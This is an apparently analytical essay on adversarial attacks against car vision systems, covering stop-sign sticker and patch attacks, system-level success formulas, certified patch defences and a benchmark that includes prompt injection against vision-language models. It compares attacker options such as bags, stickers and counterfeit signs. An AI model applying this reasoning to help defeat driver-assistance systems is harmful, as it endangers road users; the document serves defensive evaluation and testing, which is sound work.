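$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

where SysHA is the system-level measure for hiding attacks and SysAA the one for appearing attacks. They used these to recalculate the success of white-box attacks on stop signs within 30 metres, averaging over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second.

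| Hiding attack | Average over the distance ranges | Lowest rate in any range | With spatial memory (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The choice of measure can also reverse which attack looks stronger. Over individual frames, SIB's white-box hiding attack works about three times as often as its appearing attack. When spatial memory is included, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. Improvements to an appearing attack may matter less than frame-level results suggest. One design feature raised RP2's average success over frames by 22 percentage points but raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

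An attack that changes one sign into another also depends on which reading the car keeps. If the car keeps the sign it memorised first, the attacker must cause the misreading while the car is still far from the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, the speed limit the car uses depends on its last reading before it passes the sign. The team did not test which rule the cars follow.

### How far the formulas can be trusted

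Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the chances are independent, but adjacent frames show nearly the same sign in nearly the same light. A pattern that fools the detector now will probably fool it a moment later. Multiplying may therefore understate how often hiding succeeds and overstate how often appearing does. If all five chances always had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed with probability $x$. At $x=0.5$, the hiding rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.1% to 50%, depending on how strongly the chances are linked.

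Something about the patterns that succeeded against C2 probably made it miss the stop sign repeatedly, rather than by chance each time. C2 can memorise a sign after a one-second view, and if it could detect a clean stop sign from 30 metres, it had more than 13 seconds to do so at 5 mph. If each second were an independent chance to detect the sign, an attack would have to work in about 98% of those seconds to have even a 50% chance of succeeding in all three runs.

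Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, also found that errors came in long runs. They sampled 8 to 12 frames, half a second apart, as a simulated car approached a patch on a bus shelter or billboard. The patches produced the unsafe recommendation in about 75% of frames, and failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. If errors at that rate were independent, the longest run in ten frames would be about five.

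The low test speed also matters, because a slower car has more chances to detect a sign. Suppose an attack hides a sign with probability 0.9 in each second and the car can detect the sign from 30 metres. The formula gives the attack a 24% chance of success at 5 mph and a 75% chance at 25 mph. Some patterns that failed on the rooftop might therefore work on a road.

The memorisation time $t$ is also uncertain and has a large effect on SysHA. At 25 mph, RP2's rates give a SysHA of 10.5% if memorising takes one second and 1.1% if it takes half a second. The recalculated transfer rates for six academic detectors average 12.6%, not far from the 6.67% in the commercial cars, but this is weak evidence for the formula because the calculation assumed speeds of at least 25 mph.

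Spatial memory also can't explain all the failed attacks. C1 had no such memory in the tests, yet it resisted every attack, while C2 had one and was the only car fooled. The simplest explanation for C1's resistance is that the patterns did not transfer to its model. Chance could also explain some of the failures, because an attack that fails in all three runs of a given combination could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (the 95% upper bound).

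Finally, a correct display doesn't mean that a car would stop in time. RP2's lowest success rate is between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, where a car has a good chance of detecting and memorising it, but at 25 mph a car needs about 10 metres to stop even with hard braking. If we count only the ranges beyond 10 metres, with one second to memorise, RP2's SysHA rises from 10.5% to 43%. The same calculation for a clean sign, using the 2023 measurements of YOLOv2, gives 48%. The higher figure therefore reflects the detector's short range, and system-level measures need a clean baseline just as frame-level measures do.

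### When the model plans the drive

Other researchers have used closed-loop testing, in which the simulated car acts on its errors, so each wrong decision changes what the camera records next. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three complete driving systems from a public competition without altering their code. The attacker knew the vision model fully but not the rest of the system, and placed a patch on a surface such as the road or a building.

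Patches meant to stop the car often worked across systems. Steering it out of its lane was harder, because other parts of the system could override the model. Two of the systems predict a series of points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller turns these into steering and speed. If the points lead too far from the next position on the GPS route, a rule makes the car steer towards that position instead. The attacker must find an error small enough to avoid triggering the rule but large enough to take the car out of its lane.

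Simple interference is a strong alternative to an adversarial example for stopping a car, as the cone protests in San Francisco showed. The protesters' method doesn't offer an equally simple way to steer a car out of its lane, but the route check and the controller offer the most protection against steering attacks.

Additional sensors don't always protect a driving system from attacks on its cameras. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the cameras of two simulated driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, which also use lidar to measure distances with laser light. They simulated blur from sound waves acting on the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and image changes computed to add ghost objects. The driving score fell by up to 99%.

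That score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that stops for good near the start also scores close to zero, so a 99% drop doesn't necessarily mean a crash. Still, the blur and the stripes did not have to be tuned to the driving model, so an attacker who can disturb the camera this way may have little reason to design a pattern.

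A sensor helps only if it measures something relevant and the system gives it enough weight. Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest using lidar to check the camera's pedestrian detections, though they don't consider this a complete defence. Lidar can register a person's body whatever is printed on their shirt, but it is less useful for telling whether a roadside sign says "STOP".

Combining several similar models may not help much either. In the earlier study of patches on advertising panels, Fernandez and colleagues combined the recommendations of several vision-language models. This lowered the attack's success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded about 60% of the time. All the models used the same kind of camera image, so one patch could mislead several of them.

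Those results are for recommended actions in frames from recorded approaches. The team describes the test as closed-loop, but a wrong recommendation in one frame did not change the next frame, so we can't tell from the study how often a car would have hit the pedestrian. *Off the Rails* (2026) goes a step further and examines the path a car plans. In tests on recorded driving logs, a patch raised the share of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for a planner called DiffusionDrive. In a detailed test on one log, the patches mainly led to frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or the wrong way.

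### Maps and drivers

The commercial-car tests can't show how much a map helps, because the signs stood temporarily on a rooftop and no map could have contained them. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that 12 of 13 car brands with sign recognition mention only cameras in their manuals or on their websites. It would be unwise to assume that these cars use a map, although the omission doesn't prove that they don't.

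A car that does use a map can still stop at a recorded stop sign when an attacker has covered it with a bag or altered it with stickers. This protection depends on the map being current and on what the car does when the map and camera disagree. The map can't correct the attack if the car always follows the camera, but a car that always follows the map will miss a new sign put up by a road crew. Stopping whenever either the map or the camera shows a stop sign prevents most attacks that hide signs, but a false sign can still make the car stop.

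In cars like C1 to C4, the driver is the most obvious safeguard. If stickers leave the word "STOP" legible, an attentive driver can still brake, whatever the display shows. But a driver who relies on the car to brake may react too late. At 25 mph, someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 17 metres before touching the brake and needs another 10 metres to stop. Automatic braking could start as late as 10 metres from the line, and a driver who waits until then to see whether the car will brake can't stop in time.

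### Stickers and a bag after every correction

These corrections mostly strengthen the case for using a bag instead of stickers to make a car run a stop sign. If the bag covers the sign throughout the approach, $x$ is 1 and so is $x^m$, however many chances the car has, and there is no earlier detection for the car to remember. Stickers that hide the sign 90% of the time at each of five independent chances hide it at all five only 59% of the time. A bag also hides the word "STOP" from the driver, while stickers usually leave it readable. With either attack, a map or a view of cross traffic can correct the car's error.

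The commercial tests also suggest that stickers have a lower chance of success than the invented 0.2 in the earlier comparison of costs. Only 2 of the 12 stop-sign combinations worked, and the rest of the car or the driver could still correct the resulting error. An attacker who can test patterns on a car like C2, and doesn't have to fool whatever car comes along, could do much better by choosing one of the two that worked every time.

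Spatial memory creates a problem for brief interference. An attacker who hides the sign as a chosen car arrives, with a hand-held board or projected light, must do so before the car can memorise the sign. In a car like C2, one second of clear view may be enough to defeat either method, even if the sign stays hidden from then on.

If a car remembers signs it has detected, a designed pattern becomes a better alternative to a counterfeit stop sign, because it has to fool the car only once. The counterfeit should work at nearly every chance, but a pattern with a 50% chance of working on each of five independent tries will work at least once 96.9% of the time. The counterfeit is then hardly more reliable, so the choice depends mainly on cost and on whether people would notice a false sign. However, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, so they haven't shown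 that a designed pattern would make those cars detect a false sign.

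## What a robustness result proves under each set of limits

Every measurement of a defence covers only some attacks, just as the tests on commercial cars covered only hiding attacks. Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered images that an attacker may make from an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The worst-case accuracy of a model $f$ is

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

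The term in brackets is 1 if the model labels every image in $S(x)$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. $R(S)$ is the average of this term over the original images. Adding changes to $S$ can lower $R(S)$ but never raise it, so a high score for a small set doesn't guarantee a high score for a larger or different set.

Researchers can seldom calculate $R(S)$ exactly. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on it, because the attack may miss a change that fools the model. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only images for which researchers can prove that no change in $S$ fools the model, and they may be unable to prove this for some safe images.

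### Digits with free backgrounds

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 on a classifier of handwritten digits. Madry and colleagues had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Many researchers had tried to break this defence within that limit, and none had succeeded.

Gilmer and colleagues replaced the bound with a requirement that the digit stay recognisable. They left every bright pixel and its near neighbours alone and changed the rest of the picture as much as they liked. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried another line if the classifier still got the digit right. This attack required no knowledge of the model and found an error in a median of six queries.

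A larger norm bound would not have solved this. The altered pictures were so far from the originals that a bound large enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits.

Training on pictures with random lines would probably make a classifier resist random lines, but perhaps not the next harmless change an attacker tries. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest training on some kinds of harmless change and testing on others. The SCOOTER experiments showed the same weakness in photographs, where one recolouring attack nearly always fooled a classifier trained against small pixel changes.

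### Ordinary errors and Goodfellow's dissent

The test-set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing, works against any model with a test error above zero, which included every defence Gilmer and colleagues surveyed. Many of those defences also made more errors on unaltered images than an undefended model, so they were more vulnerable to this attack. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a higher test error makes a system less secure, unless they can argue otherwise for a particular use.

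Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper and of some of the earliest work on small adversarial changes, disagreed in a separate subsection. He thinks the number of possible errors usually matters little for security compared with whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. His example is an attack that changes each image in a single calculated step. The resulting images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but most undefended models get nearly all of them wrong.

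Goodfellow also argued that a test set of ordinary images is too optimistic, because it assumes that no attacker is ever present, while a test made up entirely of attacks is too pessimistic. If a share $\pi$ of inputs comes from an attacker, the expected error is

$$E = (1-\pi)\,e_0 + \pi\,e_1$$

where $e_0$ is the error rate on ordinary inputs and $e_1$ the rate under attack. In one comparison that he cites, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. Its gain under attack must therefore have been about 13 times its loss on ordinary inputs. A third model was never the best choice for any value of $\pi$, although it resisted attacks better than the undefended model did.

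Which view fits a physical attack depends largely on which objects the attack has to work on. If an attacker can search a whole city for a sign that a car misreads, every additional ordinary error helps. But an attacker who has to use one particular sign, or wants a template that works on many, needs the kind of repeatable error that Goodfellow describes.

Researchers can also have reasons to study norm bounds that are unrelated to security. Goodfellow and others originally proposed the problem as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to other problems. If a small enough change never alters the correct label, researchers can test a model on a huge number of new images without having anyone label them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions mostly optimised the measure itself and did not carry over. Goodfellow still considers work on norm bounds useful basic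 research, because it can expose faults in neural networks and may later matter for security.

The two sides agree on most of the practical advice. Both want tests that resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, including any attackers. Their joint paper also recommends presenting work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning, unless the researchers can name a realistic attacker. The two sides disagree about how much an increase in ordinary errors should count against a defence.

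### A certificate for one sticker

A certified patch defence comes with a proof that no patch of a stated size can change its answer on certain images. PatchCleanser, a widely used method from 2022, covers parts of the picture with masks that are large enough, and overlap enough, that at least one completely hides the patch wherever the attacker puts it.

The defence applies one mask at a time and classifies each masked picture. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each picture that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask in turn. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns it. If none does, it returns the majority answer.

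Suppose the classifier outputs the correct label $y$ for the clean picture under every pair of masks. If there is a sticker on the sign, one mask hides it, and the result is identical to the clean picture under that mask. The classifier therefore outputs $y$, and still does when the defence adds any second mask. If the classifier outputs a wrong label under another mask, the defence rejects that label, because adding the mask that hides the sticker changes the output to $y$. The defence therefore returns $y$ whatever the sticker looks like.

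Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to 43 types of German road sign. They assumed one square patch covering 2.4% of the picture and used 36 masks, which can be applied singly or in pairs in 666 ways. An ordinary classifier almost never classified a picture correctly under all 666, because a mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 from an 80. The team then trained the classifier on pictures with pairs of these masks applied. The table gives accuracy for a standard network, ResNet-50, on 2,000 test pictures.

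| Test | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean signs, with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Signs with a computed patch, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Signs with a computed patch, with PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against every patch of that size | 4.8% | 60.0% |

With the new training, the defence's worst-case accuracy on these pictures must be between 60.0% and 85.7%. It is probably below 85.7%, because the team designed each patch against the undefended network and placed it at random. All the patches were digital.

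The defence also raises the error rate on clean signs from 0.8% for the ordinary network to 6.3%, which helps an attacker who only waits for ordinary errors. By Goodfellow's formula, if all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worth using against the tested patches only if they appear in more than about 38% of pictures. That threshold would be about 8% for an attacker who could always fool the ordinary network and who beat the defence on every uncertified picture. Attacks on real roads seem far rarer than either figure, so the case for this defence depends on errors under attack being much more harmful than ordinary ones.

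### Changes that the certificate leaves out

On a sign 75 cm wide that fills the picture, the assumed patch is about 12 cm square. A slightly larger sticker can be placed so that no mask covers it completely. In the 32-pixel version of the test, masks nine pixels wide start every five pixels. A patch six pixels wide that starts at the fifth pixel extends one pixel beyond the first mask and starts one pixel before the second. The attacker needs to find only one such position. Blur in the camera spreads a sticker's colours into nearby pixels, so a real sticker may have to be a little smaller than the stated size to stay within the guarantee.

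| Change | Does the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|
| One sticker that stays within the assumed square | Yes, on certified pictures |
| A larger sticker | No, because it may stick out of every mask |
| Two small stickers far apart | No, because one mask can't hide both |
| A projector or shadow across the sign | No, because pixels change over too wide an area |
| A sticker that makes the detector crop the sign differently | No, because the whole picture shifts |
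| An advertisement that the model reads as a sign | No, because there is no certified picture of a sign to begin with |

A certificate provides no evidence about whether an attack outside its guarantee will succeed. It can also guarantee a wrong answer, because the model's output would stay the same even if a small sticker covered by the guarantee changed the number that a person reads on the sign.

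This type of defence can cover two patches, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MRCert* that it then needs up to four masks at a time instead of two. With 36 masks to choose from, the number of combinations to check would rise from 666 to 66,711, and four masks could hide nearly a third of the picture.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that the usual certificate applies to a clean picture, which a car doesn't have when it meets an altered sign. If a sticker would fool the undefended model, the model's labels for the masked and unmasked pictures differ, and the check fails. The defence may still return the correct label, but it can't certify that label. MRCert uses additional masks to certify some pictures that already contain a patch. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it did so for 35.1% of pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide. That patch has a quarter of the area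 of the 32-pixel one that *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes as usual for ImageNet tests. The new guarantee also assumes at most one patch per picture.

Scores on ImageNet look better than those on road signs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists PatchCleanser at 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against one patch covering 2% of the picture. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report 75.5% with only one round of masks. They arrange the masks so that exactly $k$ of them hide any patch of a known size. If the answers disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times.

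This rule seems to leave a gap. The classifier gives the correct answer under the $k$ masks that hide the patch, but the patch is at least partly visible under all the others. If the patch caused the same wrong answer under exactly $k$ of those and left the rest correct, the defence would return the wrong label. Lyu and colleagues' theorems concern whether the masks cover the patch, and coverage alone does not rule this out. PatchCleanser's second round exists to resolve such cases, so the 75.5% may not be the same kind of guarantee as the 62.1%.

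### A benchmark that allows one attempt

Benchmarks also restrict the attacker, sometimes in ways their names do not suggest. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tests 13 vision-language models on 832 questions about pictures from seven areas, including driving, robot manipulation and grasping. A question might ask what a vehicle will do next, or whether a robot has completed a task. The benchmark includes twelve attack methods. The attacker has no access to the target model, prepares each attack on other models and gets one attempt. The table shows how often each of six conditions led to a wrong answer, averaged over the models.

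| Method | What the attacker controls | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | 32.9% |
| PhysPatch | Small pixel changes within chosen regions | 33.0% |
| ImageMix | A second picture blended faintly into the first | 44.8% |
| FigStep | An extra picture containing misleading text | 49.4% |
| Chain-of-Attack | Small changes to any pixel | 54.6% |
| PromptInject | The text of the question | 64.8% |

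The first row is in effect a test-set attack, so its figure should be subtracted from the others before they are compared. After that subtraction, PhysPatch adds 0.1 percentage points and PromptInject about 32. ImageMix adds about 12 without any optimisation, so part of the effect of the stronger visual attacks may come from cruder disturbance of the picture.

"Physical" describes the tasks in this benchmark. Lou and colleagues applied every attack digitally. The most successful method requires changing the question that a car's model receives, which an attacker with only a sticker can't do. The rules for PhysPatch are stricter than physical limits. They allow each pixel to change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, while a printed sticker can replace a white surface with a black one. The 33.0% therefore doesn't show that printed patches are harmless.

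The team partly tested the effect of a camera by rotating, resizing and brightening or darkening attacked pictures before showing them to one model. These changes reduced wrong answers from 49.5% to 42.2% for FOA-Attack, which changes pixels slightly across the picture. For Chain-of-Attack, wrong answers rose from 55.2% to 58.2%, and neither result replaces a test with printed pictures.

The three defences process the input before the model receives it. BlueSuffix, which rewrites suspicious text and cleans up the picture, cut PromptInject's success rate from 65.6% to 43.9% on nine models. It did not help against FigStep, whose rate rose from 49.1% to 50.8%. FreqPure, which filters the picture, cut FOA-Attack's success rate from 48.1% to 42.4%. PAD, which finds and removes patches, made almost no difference in any of the reported comparisons. None of them included a patch attack, so they don't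 show whether PAD works against patches.

The rules also leave out attackers who know the model, who design against the defence, or who can try again, for example by drawing random lines until one works. Each test uses a single picture, so the scores don't cover a pattern that has to keep working as the camera approaches. A wrong answer is also not always dangerous. People judged 50.6% of the wrong answers that the attacks aimed for in driving and manipulation to be unsafe to act on.

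### A specification for a car that brakes for stop signs

The following specification is for a hypothetical driver-assistance system that reads signs with a camera and brakes for stop signs at up to 30 mph. The limits and thresholds are proposals, and a manufacturer or regulator could choose others. Attacker A wants the car to miss a real stop sign that people can still read. Attacker B wants it to brake for an advertisement.

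| Field | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One standard stop sign, given | Any poster design, chosen by the attacker |
| Changes allowed | Up to three flat printed stickers on at most 20% of the sign's face | One printed poster up to 75 cm wide on a roadside pole |
| Changes forbidden | Covers, lights and contact with the car | Copies or pictures of traffic signs, lights and contact with the car |
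| Knowledge | Can test 20 designs on a car of the same model, but can't inspect its software | The same |
| Correct action | Stop at the line | Keep driving |
| Check with people | At least 95 of 100 read "STOP" from the driver's position | At least 95 of 100 report no traffic sign |
| Control | Random stickers of the same size and colours | An ordinary advertisement of the same size and colours |
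| Simple interference | A bag over the sign | A counterfeit stop sign |
| Failure | The car crosses the line without stopping | The car brakes harder than 3 m/s² |

The test takes place on a closed track at 15 and 30 mph, at noon and at dusk, with a safety driver who intervenes only after the result is clear. The team first tries each attacker's 20 designs a few times. It then tests the most successful design in 59 new runs, spread across the speeds and times of day. The team excludes the earlier runs from the result because the best of 20 designs may have succeeded partly by luck.

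A single failure in the 59 runs means the product fails against that attacker. If there are no failures and the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack design's true success rate is about 5%. That bound applies to one design under the tested conditions, so a pass doesn't prove that all the allowed changes are safe.

The control with random stickers also needs 59 runs. If designed and random stickers were equally effective, the chance that five failures would all come from the designed ones is about 3%. For four failures, it is about 6%. Four failures would still fail the product, but the team couldn't yet claim with the usual confidence that the computed pattern caused them.

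The runs with simple interference show how much a pass matters. With a bag over the sign, the car can't be expected to read "STOP", so the team sends a dummy vehicle across the junction and checks whether the car brakes for it. If the car hits the dummy, an attacker who only wants a crash doesn't need stickers, and the manufacturer should fix that problem first. In Attacker B's case, the car will probably brake for a good counterfeit sign, so resistance to the poster matters only against an attacker who needs people not to notice a sign.

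A certificate like the one for German road signs would cover only those of Attacker A's designs that use a single small sticker, and none of Attacker B's. Results for an attacker with a projector would need a separate column, with its own limits on distance and brightness, because neither set of runs tests projected light.
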